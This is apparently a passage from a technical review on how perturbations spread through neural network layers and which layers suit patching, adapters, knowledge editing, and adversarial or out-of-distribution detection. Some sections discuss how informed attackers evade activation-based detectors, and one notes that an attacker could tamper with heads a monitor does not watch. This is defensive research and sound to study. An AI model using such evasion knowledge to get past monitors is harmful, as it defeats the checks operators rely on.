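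A model can belong to the second group and still end with a smaller distance than it started with. For homophones in Llama-3-8B, the deepest third of layers diverged 3.25 times as much as the shallowest third, yet the distance at the last layer was about a third lower than at layer 0. The distance must therefore drop sharply just after layer 0 or just before the output. Comparing only the first and last layers would miss the growth in between.

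The shape of the profile seems to depend more on the model than on the task. In Phi-3.5 and Mistral, profiles from three benchmarks had correlations above 0.95. But the size of the divergence poorly predicted which model would fail. With three further kinds of typing error, the final distance was 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5 and 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3-8B, yet Llama kept 87–90% of its correct answers while Phi kept 60–72%. A warning threshold set on one model could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

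### Divergence and patching favour opposite ends of the network

Across layers, divergence and patching recovery are strongly negatively correlated in the two models that passed the identity-patch check, which restores all layers at once. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Model | Passed the check | Divergence and patching recovery | Divergence and adapter benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Yes | −0.88 | −0.55 |
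| Llama-3-8B | Yes | −0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | No | −0.75 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No | 0.39 | 0.09 |

These correlations rest on less data than they appear to. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so all the layers of a model provide only about as much evidence as three to five independent ones. The patching results come from 50 pairs of prompts for Phi-3.5 and 100 for Llama-3-8B. Gemma's correlation has the opposite sign, which Labiosa and colleagues attribute to unreliable patching. That is plausible, but the same doubt applies to Mistral's result, which supports their finding.

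Depth alone could also produce much of the negative correlation. In Llama-3-8B, divergence rises through the network. Patching recovery should fall with depth on long answers, because a deeper patch leaves more perturbed activations in place. A rising curve and a falling curve will have a strong negative correlation even if no individual layer plays a special role. The disagreement still matters in practice, because choosing a layer by divergence would favor late layers, while choosing by patching would favor early ones.

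Phi-3.5 is harder to explain. Its divergence is highest in the early layers, and patching also works best there, at layers 1 to 8, so the two measures should correlate positively. One possible explanation is that the divergence drops steeply over the first few layers and then rises slowly. A rank correlation ignores the size of the initial drop, so it would mostly reflect the slow rise.

Similarly, the attention heads in GPT-2 whose attention spread out most were generally not the ones where patching helped most. Chan and colleagues found that, with 30% random tokens, patching recovered the most in heads that promote copies of the tokens they attend to. This copying tendency had a rank correlation of 0.74 with recovery of the model's prediction error, but only 0.13 with how much more spread out a head's attention became. The spread correlated most strongly (0.57) with how much a head acts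 as an induction head, continuing patterns that occurred earlier in the text.

### Adapters do least harm in the deepest layers

For the third map, Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters in windows of about five layers, on perturbed problems paired with correct solutions. The table shows the change in accuracy on perturbed problems, in percentage points, averaged over the six types of error and three training runs. Qwen has fewer layers, so some of its windows differ.

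| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Most adapters made the models worse at the problems they were supposed to fix. The best result was a gain of 1.1 points, from adapters in the last layers of Llama-3-8B. Labiosa and colleagues left Mistral out of the comparison because the learning rate was probably too high, and Gemma because no adapter changed its accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

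Their explanation is "cascade disruption". An adapter changes the activations for every input, including clean ones, so every later layer receives activations that differ from those it was trained on. When the researchers ran clean text through the adapted models, the earliest windows caused the most total disruption and the deepest caused the least. Widening the adapted window in the middle of Phi-3.5 from three layers to five and then seven increased the loss from 2.8 points to 5.3 and 7.8. The adapters had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, which fits the idea that small disruptions build up over a long written solution.

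Cascade disruption explains why adapters are safest in the deepest layers, but not why they do the most harm in the middle ones. Adapters in the earliest windows disrupted clean text the most, yet they lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.5 points. The paper's claim that the layers its diagnostics flag are the worst places for an adapter is therefore too strong. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered accuracy by about one point, compared with more than five at layers 10 to 14. When the researchers later retrained the adapters and filled the gap in the Llama column, layers 10 to 14 were the worst there too, at −12.2 points.

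Before the sweep, the researchers had predicted that adapters would do less damage away from the flagged layers. They count two successes and one failure:

- In Qwen2.5-7B the prediction held. Layers 24–27 did 8.1 points better than layers 8–11.
- In Llama-3-8B it also held, with layers 27–31 doing 7.5 points better than layers 5–9.
- In Phi-3.5 they scored it as a failure, because no window gave a meaningful improvement.

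Two measures based on Qwen's weights and gradients had picked layers 8–11 as the best place for an adapter. The sweep is good evidence against those two measures, but we can infer little from it about divergence or patching.

Scoring mistakes can easily create an apparent repair. An earlier version of the experiment limited the models to 100 tokens and scored unfinished solutions as empty. One adapter in the middle of Phi-3.5 seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points under that limit, but it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the model had enough tokens to finish.

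### An apparent conflict over repairing Llama-3

Han and colleagues fine-tuned layers 3 to 5 of Llama-3-8B, where patching had worked well, and repaired 25 of 222 flipped answers (11.3%). But Labiosa and colleagues found that adapters in nearly the same layers lowered accuracy.

The two results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Labiosa and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which falls when a repair breaks previously correct answers. Han and colleagues counted wrong answers that became correct, but did not report how many correct answers the repair broke. If the model had 300 correct answers before the repair, breaking 25 of them would cancel the whole gain. One entry in their results, for a weight edit in Qwen, is −2 out of 180. A count of regained answers can't be negative, so they may have scored that edit differently.

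Testing only on failures also favours any intervention, because the test set has no correct answers that the intervention could make wrong. Comparing the intervention with a random weight change of the same size would show how many of the 25 repairs came from restoring the right computation.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

A similar disagreement arose earlier in research on editing facts. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer for ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing different layers.

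The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13).

This result arises partly because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the true answer from a noisy version of the subject, which is nearly the situation that causal tracing creates.

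Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods address different questions. Tracing shows where a fact is carried during normal processing, while an edit may override that information from another layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit could do this. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but any other value would change the output. Copying A's whole activation into B's run has no effect. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns B's activation from (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which changes the output. The patch works through a pathway that neither prompt normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show that patches along a single direction correspond approximately to edits like ROME's, so an edit can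 succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. Earlier work had used simple classifiers to find 16 heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to encode truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful, and the same edits to random heads usually did not. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across the model. They also tried editing single heads, and five of the 24 they picked at random were as effective, though the classifiers had not rated any of the five highly.

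### Later evidence on localization and editing

Newer studies suggest that the answer depends on the model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden tokens in stages instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the strength of the tracing effect and the success of edits varied almost identically across layers (a rank correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. In both models, tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating a fact, one based on gradients and one on disabling MLP blocks (correlations between 0.90 and 0.98), so the mismatch in Dream isn't a sign that tracing was unreliable. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with stronger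 tracing effects also gave better edits in the models it studied.

Even where tracing is informative on average, it can be unstable for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. Trying edits on a sample of facts may be a better way to choose a layer. On one set of biographical facts in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026), GPT-2 XL scored 0.83 with the best single layer for the whole set, 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, and 0.69 when the layer was chosen by causal tracing.

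Localization can still be valuable when it finds the right target. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on personal details about invented people, letting this training change only certain weights. Existing removal methods mostly missed these weights, and attacks could recover the details. When the researchers supplied the correct weights, even a simple method removed the details thoroughly. However, they had scattered these weights at random through nearly all the layers, so identifying a single layer could not have located them all.

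### Where failing inputs become distinguishable

Labiosa and colleagues obtained their most relevant finding for monitoring without adapters or patches. At each layer, they compared the divergence of inputs that made the model fail with that of perturbed inputs it still answered correctly. They then calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

In Phi-3.5, d was close to zero in layers 0 to 14 for most types of error. Failing and surviving inputs began to separate at layers 20 to 27, and d peaked at layers 28 to 32, at about 0.4 to 0.6 for most errors and 0.9 for homophones. The other four models also showed the clearest separation in their deep layers. Patching in Phi-3.5 worked best at layers 1 to 8 and had no benefit from about layer 18 onward. Divergence therefore barely distinguishes failing inputs from surviving ones at the layers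 where patching works best.

The late signal is real but weak. If the divergences follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, and a d of 0.9 to an AUC of 0.74. Labiosa and colleagues also found that divergence at the final layer alone predicted failure only weakly. Some separation near the output is expected here too, since failing means a changed answer. This makes the late layers less useful for explaining a failure, but an operator could still use them as a warning. The greater obstacle is still that the operator has no clean run to compare against.

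### Restoring, repairing and monitoring

Restoring, repairing and monitoring require different things of a layer. Restoring activations by patching requires the clean input, but a repair has to work without it. The repair, whether an adapter or an edit, applies a learned change to every input, so it should go in a layer where the change can help with perturbed inputs without damaging the rest. A monitor only reads activations, so it can't disrupt later layers, but it needs a layer where activations differ between harmful and ordinary inputs.

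A layer can be poor for repair but good for monitoring. Suppose that by layer 25 the perturbation has determined the answer and the information has spread to many tokens. Restoring one token there would achieve little, and an adapter might be unable to recover the lost information. But if perturbed inputs all move the activation in an unusual direction, a detector at layer 25 could recognize them easily. Conversely, restoring an early layer may repair every answer even though the perturbed activations there look like those of any unusual but harmless sentence.

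Wang and Veitch argue that their result also rules out monitoring behaviour through localized heads, because changes to unrelated heads can alter the same behaviour. This is a serious problem for an operator who watches only a few heads for tampering, since an attacker could change others. It is less serious for an operator who monitors the residual stream, because a change to an earlier head has to pass through the stream to affect the output, and a later layer might still reveal it.

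Studies that compare reading a property with controlling it are more relevant to monitoring. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, a classifier identified emotions best from layer 27, while adding a steering vector changed the output's emotion most at layer 20. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found a smaller gap in one diffusion language model, where classifiers did best at layer 8 and steering worked best at layers 5 to 7, and no gap in a second. A monitor, however, has to detect a problem with the input or the model rather than an emotion conveyed by the text, and the best layer for that could be different again.

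## Detecting adversarial inputs from unusual growth between layers

An adversarial edit is too small to notice but changes the network's answer, so its effect must grow somewhere inside the network. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct attempts to use that growth to detect adversarial inputs. Yun and colleagues hypothesize that most of the growth occurs in a few steps between layers, whereas the effect of a harmless change, such as cropping the image, stays about the same size throughout. The current version of the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

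### Growth in clean and attacked pairs

For each pair of images, the size of the change at stage k is

d(k) = ‖z′(k) − z(k)‖² / D(k)

where z and z′ are the clean and perturbed activations and D is how many numbers each contains. Dividing by D gives the average squared change per number, which makes wide and narrow layers comparable. The growth from one stage to the next is

A(k) = d(k+1) / (d(k) + 0.0001)

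The small constant prevents division by zero.

A differs from layer gain because it uses squares and corrects for the number of dimensions. Reversing both steps gives a lower bound on the gain, and therefore on the local Lipschitz constant:

√(A(k) × D(k+1) / D(k)) ≤ gain ≤ local Lipschitz constant

If the ratio A is 36 and the activations shrink from 400 numbers to 100, the gain is at least √(36 / 4) = 3, so the ratio shows much less amplification than it seems to.

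Yun and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 12 combinations of three image datasets and four convolutional networks, dividing each network into seven or eight steps. The harmless changes were random crops, mirror images and random noise. For each step, they set a limit at the average ratio for harmless changes plus three standard deviations. At least one step exceeded its limit in 87.5% of attacked pairs and 3.6% of harmless ones. The rate for attacked pairs ranged from 76.4% to 99.9% across four standard attacks.

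The 3.6% is low largely by design, since the limit is above nearly all harmless ratios. The 87.5% is more informative, but it depends on which changes count as harmless. Cropping or mirroring a picture alters its pixels far more than an attack does, and image classifiers usually learn to ignore such changes by training on cropped and mirrored pictures. Random noise is therefore a fairer comparison. A related test combined the largest ratio with a second score. It caught 96.1% of attacks when its threshold was set using only crops, but 79.8% when the threshold was set using only noise.

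### Why 70% of the sum is not 70% of the growth

In attacked pairs, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all the ratios on average. Yun and colleagues take this as evidence that the growth is concentrated in one place. But ratios multiply from layer to layer, so a share of their sum is not a share of the total growth. The largest of four ratios can make up 70% of the sum in very different networks:

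| Four ratios | Largest as share of sum | Total change | Largest as share of growth, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 7 times | 100% |
| 14, 2, 2, 2 | 70% | 112 times | 56% |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 70% | 70,000 times | 38% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 70% | 0.0007 times | No growth |

In the last row, every step shrinks the perturbation. Squaring also exaggerates the concentration. Without squaring, the ratios in the first row would be 2.65, 1, 1 and 1, and the largest would make up only 47% of the sum. Shares measured in doublings avoid both problems.

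The paper also doesn't report this figure for harmless pairs. If their largest ratio made up 70% of the sum too, concentration would not indicate whether an input was an attack.

### Detecting attacks without the clean image

The ratios require both the clean and perturbed versions of an image, but an operator has only the one it receives. Yun and colleagues therefore replace the ratios with two scores that work on a single image. Both scores come from small add-ons trained on harmless images, which leave the classifier unchanged.

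Recovery Testing checks whether a network's earlier activations are consistent with its final embedding, the last activation before the logits. For each earlier layer, a small network learns to reconstruct that layer's activation from the final embedding. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the reconstructions are close to the real activations. If an attack makes the cat's embedding resemble a dog's but barely changes the early activations, the reconstructed early activations will be those of a dog and won't match the real ones.

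Yun and colleagues prove that the error must rise if the attack moves an earlier activation sufficiently further than it moves the reconstruction. By the same argument, the error must also rise if the attack moves the reconstruction sufficiently further than the activation, as in the cat example. The error measures a mismatch between two layers, so a large error at layer 20 doesn't mean that the perturbation grew there.

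The score combines how uneven the errors are with how large they are:

RT = (ln n − H) × ln(average error)

Here n is the number of reconstructed layers and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, which is highest when all the errors are equal. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, because the first factor is zero. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average but give a score of 0.78.

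Recovery Testing can't check the logits, because no later activation exists from which to reconstruct them. Logit-layer Testing compares the image with slightly transformed copies of itself, which take the place of the missing clean version. Training adjusts the transformations so that they alter the features of harmless images but not the predictions. For each copy, the score is

LT = ln(uncertainty × change in prediction / change in features)

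where uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction for the untransformed image. The final score is the average over the copies. If the features change by 4 units in two images, but the prediction changes by 0.02 in one and 0.8 in the other, the second has a ratio 40 times as large. Attacked images may react this strongly because the attack has left them close to a boundary between classes.

Much of this score's success depends on the uncertainty term, which does not measure growth. On CIFAR-10, removing that term lowered the average AUC from 0.981 to 0.802. Removing the change in features lowered it to 0.813, and removing the change in prediction lowered it only to 0.939.

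### Combining the scores and setting a threshold

The two scores have different scales, so Yun and colleagues convert each one to its percentile among harmless images and then to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. They square the two results and add them. An image at the 97.7th percentile on one score and the 50th on the other gets 2² + 0² = 4. Because of the squaring, an unusually low score raises the total as much as an unusually high one.

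The threshold comes from harmless images alone. To flag a share α of them, the operator scores n harmless images, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score. A new harmless image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible positions in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold.

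This reasoning works only if the calibration images were not used to build the detector. The reconstruction networks make smaller errors on images they trained on, so reusing those images would set the threshold too low. Yun and colleagues used 40,000 images to train the add-ons, 5,000 to compute percentiles and another 5,000 to set the threshold. The resulting false positive rate, the share of harmless images flagged, was 5.58%.

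With a small calibration set, the false positive rate can be well above the 5% target. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 calibration images, the rate averaged 5.25% but had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and in one draw in 20 it was about 8.3% or higher. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation was 0.25 points. The guarantee also requires future harmless images to resemble the calibration set, and false alarms can rise steeply when they don't.

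### Detection rates and cost

The combined score works well against attackers who do not know about the detector. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, it flagged 99.3% of images attacked with PGD, a common gradient-based method, and 84.8% to 90.5% of images under three other attacks. On ImageNet, the AUC ranged from 0.912 to above 0.999, depending on the attack. The score worked less well on a vision transformer, with an AUC as low as 0.845 on CIFAR-100.

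The results for AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, are inconsistent. Yun and colleagues report an AUC above 0.999 for it on CIFAR-10. In another table, for the same network and dataset, the detector misses 6.1% of these attacks even when it flags half of all harmless images. A detector with that miss rate can have an AUC of at most 0.97, so the two results must come from different tests.

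Combining the scores doesn't always help. Against one attack that uses only the classifier's outputs, the combined AUC was 0.960, compared with 0.975 for Logit-layer Testing alone.

With a 5% false positive rate, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If 1,000 out of a million images are attacks and the detector catches 99.3% of them, it raises 993 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Rejecting the flagged images also lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92.5% to 88.7%.

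The add-ons for ResNet-110, the CIFAR-10 classifier, have 2.59 million parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the classifier. A competing detector that uses a separate pretrained network adds 11.9 times as many. But the add-ons can be much smaller. In a test on CIFAR-100, a version with a quarter as many parameters as the classifier had an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.998 for a version 12 times its size.

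In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) train a small network on clean images to predict a classifier's last features from its early activations, and use the prediction error as the detection score. The average AUC was 0.98 over seven attacks, six classifiers and two datasets, and the detector took 0.0004 seconds per image. The method also worked on speech (AUC 0.99) and video (AUC 0.93).

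### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how the detector works can look for changes that fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score low. The relevant measure is the robust accuracy of the whole system. This is the fraction of images classified correctly before the attack that the classifier still gets right afterwards or the detector flags.

In Yun and colleagues' main test, an informed attack reduced the system's robust accuracy to between 20.7% and 23.4% at a 5% false positive rate, so the detector alone stops only about one informed attack in five. Raising the false positive rate to 25% increased robust accuracy to between 44.5% and 54.3%, but flagging a quarter of all images at random would already give 25%.

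Other activation-based detectors also do much worse against informed attackers. In a test on one classifier, the AUC of Mumcu and Yilmaz's method fell to about 0.80. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked two simpler activation-based detectors on CIFAR-10, and neither caught any of the attacked images at a 5% false positive rate. One had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it almost always scored attacked images as more normal than ordinary ones.

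Their own detector caught 38.8%. It uses a second classifier, the verifier, which they trained on attacks designed to fool both classifiers. The detector flags an image when the verifier assigns low probability to the first classifier's answer. They also used activation patterns to make the training attacks harder, but this didn't improve detection (the AUC was 0.79 with the patterns and 0.83 without). Against an attack with a different limit on the size of the change, the verifier caught only 2.7%.

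Yun and colleagues report a much better result when their detector protects an adversarially trained classifier. Robust accuracy against informed attackers was then at least 93.3%, again with a 5% false positive rate. A proof by Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, provides a way to judge this figure. It shows that any detector that is reliable against changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that is reliable up to ε/2, although the classifier is too slow to use:

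1. Take an image that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The original is within range, so the search will find at least one.
3. Use the label of the accepted image. It is at most ε from the original, so a reliable detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Yun and colleagues tested a detector against changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, so the matching classifier would have to withstand changes of up to 4/255. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at that size.

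The 93.3% covers only images that the classifier originally got right. If it classifies 85% of clean images correctly, the figure corresponds to about 79% of all images, or slightly less after subtracting those that the detector wrongly rejects. That is possible, but it would put a small network roughly level with the best classifiers of 2021. In another of Yun and colleagues' tests with an informed attack, the detector raised an adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy from 55.9% to 83.1%. They acknowledge that stronger informed attacks remain to be tested.

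### Is the layer of largest growth the best one to watch?

*A Few Large Shifts* does not show that an operator should watch the layer where the perturbation grows most. Testing this would require a separate detector for each layer and a comparison between their accuracy and the growth at each layer. Yun and colleagues did not run that experiment, and the place where the ratio was most often largest varied between datasets and networks:

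| Dataset | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Embedding to logits | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | Between the last two convolutional stages | Between the last two convolutional stages |
| ImageNet | Between the last two convolutional stages | Input to the first convolutional stage |

Part of this variation may come from the correction for dimensions. The last step in ResNet-18 normally maps an embedding of 512 numbers to one logit per class. If the difference vector's length doesn't change in this step, A is 512/10 = 51 on CIFAR-10, 5.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on ImageNet. The last step could therefore have the largest ratio on CIFAR-10 mainly because there are only ten classes. The comparison with harmless pairs is still valid because the same correction applies to both.

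The detector also depends little on concentration. On CIFAR-10, removing the factor that measures how uneven the reconstruction errors are lowered the average AUC of Recovery Testing from 0.964 to 0.954, whereas removing the factor that measures their size lowered it to 0.864. The choice of layers also mattered little. When Yun and colleagues moved the first layer included in both scores from 1 to 30, the average AUC of the combined score varied by only 0.005.

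Mumcu and Yilmaz's results suggest that a detector should compare layers instead of using only one. Their method needs early activations that the attack has barely changed, but the first layer is too far from the last features to predict them well. Activations just before the last features predict them easily, but the attack has already changed both. Using only early or only late layers lowered performance, while three randomly chosen layers worked well. *NeuroTrace* (2026) likewise argues that signals from individual layers don't show how information moves through a network, and reports that detectors using connections across layers also work on other types of attack.

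Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *GraphRectify* that a detector built for one network can't be relied on after a model upgrade, because the new network represents the same images with different activations. An operator using the method in *A Few Large Shifts* would then have to choose the layers again, retrain the reconstruction networks and image transformations, and set a new threshold.

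## Which layers reveal distribution shift

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how unusual an input is by comparing the network's activations on that input with its activations on many ordinary inputs. It needs no clean version of the input, so an operator can run it on live traffic to look for distribution shift. The operator has to choose which layers to compare, and the best choice depends on the model and the kind of shift.

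### Scoring an activation with Mahalanobis distance

A common way to score an activation is Mahalanobis distance. The operator collects one layer's activations for a large sample of ordinary inputs, then calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The squared distance of a new activation a is

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ measures each difference in units of the usual variation in that direction. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1. If only the first number differs from its mean, by 10, then D is 1, which is unremarkable. If only the second differs, by 5, then D is 5, which is very unusual, even though the activation has moved half as far. The operator then sets a threshold, such as the distance that 5% of ordinary inputs exceed.

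Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a distance-based detector in 2018 for both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial attacks. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues note in *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) that early distance-based detectors used intermediate layers, whereas most later methods rely on the last layer.

The Mahalanobis distance D can miss a shift that affects only a few directions. If an activation has 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers, D² averages 4,096 for ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 91. A shift of five standard deviations along one direction adds only 25 to that average, which gives an AUC of about 0.58. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUC above 0.999, but someone would have to know the direction in advance or learn it from labelled examples.

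### Why amplification need not help the detector

A layer can amplify a shift a hundredfold without making it easier to detect by Mahalanobis distance. In the example with two numbers, suppose the next layer multiplies the second number by 100. The unusual difference grows from 5 to 500, but the standard deviation of ordinary activations grows from 1 to 100, so D is still 5.

The same is true of any invertible linear layer W. It turns the difference a − μ into W(a − μ) and the covariance into WΣWᵀ, so the new squared distance is

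(a − μ)ᵀ Wᵀ (WΣWᵀ)⁻¹ W (a − μ) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

If a linear layer discards some directions, the distance can only stay the same or fall. The distance can rise only if the layer does something nonlinear or brings in information from other tokens. Detection depends on how much a difference grows relative to ordinary variation, which layer gain does not measure. Scores based on a classifier's confidence don't have this exact property, but they too compare an input with ordinary ones.

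### When several layers beat one

The simplest way to use several layers is to average their scores. Whether this helps depends on how similar the layers' errors are. If each of k layers separates shifted inputs from ordinary ones by d standard deviations, and the layers' scores have a correlation of ρ, the average separates them by

d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The table applies this to layers that each have a separation of 1. The last row averages one such layer with three that carry no signal.

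| Layers used | AUC |
|---|---|
| One layer | 0.76 |
| Four layers with independent scores | 0.92 |
| Four layers with a correlation of 0.8 | 0.78 |
| One useful layer and three useless ones, all independent | 0.64 |

Adding layers therefore helps most when each one is informative and they make different mistakes.

### Layers of image models

Meza De la Jara and colleagues compared layers in seven families of image models, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and vision transformers trained on labelled photographs. The ordinary images came from ImageNet, and the outliers came from four other collections: one of plants and animals, two of scenes and one of textures.

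Their scores measure confidence instead of Mahalanobis distance. For CLIP, the detector compares an image's activation with text descriptions of the known classes and applies a softmax to the similarities. It flags the image if even the best match has a low probability.

In most of the models, the last layer was the best single layer for detecting distribution shift. Some other layers did better, such as layer 3 of DINOv2, which missed fewer outliers, but the gains from other single layers were marginal and inconsistent.

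The procedure favours the last layer, however. Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed every layer's activations through the model's final classifier or projection, which was trained on the last layer's activations. An earlier layer might contain clear evidence of a shift in a form that this final step can't detect. A Mahalanobis detector would avoid the problem by using a separate mean and covariance for each layer.

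They then averaged the scores of several layers, always including the last. The table shows the share of outliers that four versions of CLIP missed when the threshold flagged 5% of ordinary images.

| CLIP version | Last layer only | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| RN50x4 (convolutional) | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger transformer) | 37.2% | 37.1% |

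Some results got worse even though the averages improved. In ViT-B/16, the share of missed textures fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but the share of missed images from one of the scene collections rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Combinations of three to six layers worked best, and longer ones tended to add noise or repeat the same information. Transformers trained on labelled images barely benefited. Their layers were more similar to one another under SVCCA than CLIP's layers were, which fits the calculation above.

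Outliers that resemble the ordinary classes were much harder to detect. On two benchmarks of such images, detection using the selected layers still missed 74.8% of them, compared with 85.1% using the last layer alone.

### Choosing layers without examples of the shift

An operator usually has no examples of future shifts, so Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose layers using only ordinary, unlabelled images. They scored these images with each candidate combination of layers, made a histogram of the scores, and picked the combination whose histogram had the lowest entropy. The entropy is 0 if all the scores fall in one bin and 1.39 if they spread evenly over four.

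Low entropy means that ordinary images get similar scores, but outliers might get those scores too. For example, a detector that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of 0 but detect no outliers. Entropy gave the best results in the researchers' comparison of selection methods, although choosing layers at random did similarly on average, with much more variation.

The best layer combinations mostly differed from one set of ordinary images to another. Only four combinations ranked in the top 50 both with ImageNet as the ordinary set and with Pascal-VOC, a smaller collection. If the candidates were all sets of up to five layers from a 12-layer model that include the last layer, there would be 562 candidates, and two randomly drawn top 50s would share about four. The ranking for one dataset may therefore be almost no help in predicting the ranking for another.

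In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two types of medical image and found that the last layer was not the best single layer for either. Early layers were best for microscope images of tissue, which the researchers attribute to the importance of fine texture. For brain scans, the researchers describe the middle layers as best in one passage and deeper layers as best in another.

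The entropy method was unstable with fewer than 1,000 ordinary brain scans. Changing the number of histogram bins could lower the AUC by up to 19.3%. Rai and colleagues therefore averaged the entropy over five bin counts before choosing up to four layers, again without using any outliers. The table gives the AUC for two medical versions of CLIP.

| Ordinary images and shift | UniMedCLIP, last layer | UniMedCLIP, selected layers | BioMedCLIP, last layer | BioMedCLIP, selected layers |
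|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, to CT | 0.552 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.973 |
| Brain MRI, to unrelated scans | 0.086 | 0.992 | 0.490 | 1.000 |
| Tissue, to other cancers, species or equipment | 0.505 | 0.546 | 0.527 | 0.364 |
| Tissue, to other kinds of cell image | 0.843 | 0.974 | 0.463 | 0.995 |

An AUC of 0.086 means the last layer scored unrelated scans as more normal than brain scans more than nine times out of ten. The selected layers corrected this almost completely. But they did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse, when tissue images came from other cancers, species or equipment. A hospital that buys a new microscope scanner faces this kind of shift, so the near-perfect scores elsewhere in the table are a poor guide to how well the detector would work at that hospital.

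### Which layers to retrain after a shift

The best layers for adapting a model to a shift also depend on what has changed. In 2022, Yoonho Lee and colleagues studied surgical fine-tuning, which retrains only some of a network's layers on data from the new distribution. Retraining the first few layers worked best for image corruptions, while retraining later layers worked best for other kinds of shift. This may be because blur or noise changes the pixels but not what the picture shows, so an adjusted early layer can give the rest of the network features like those it was trained on.

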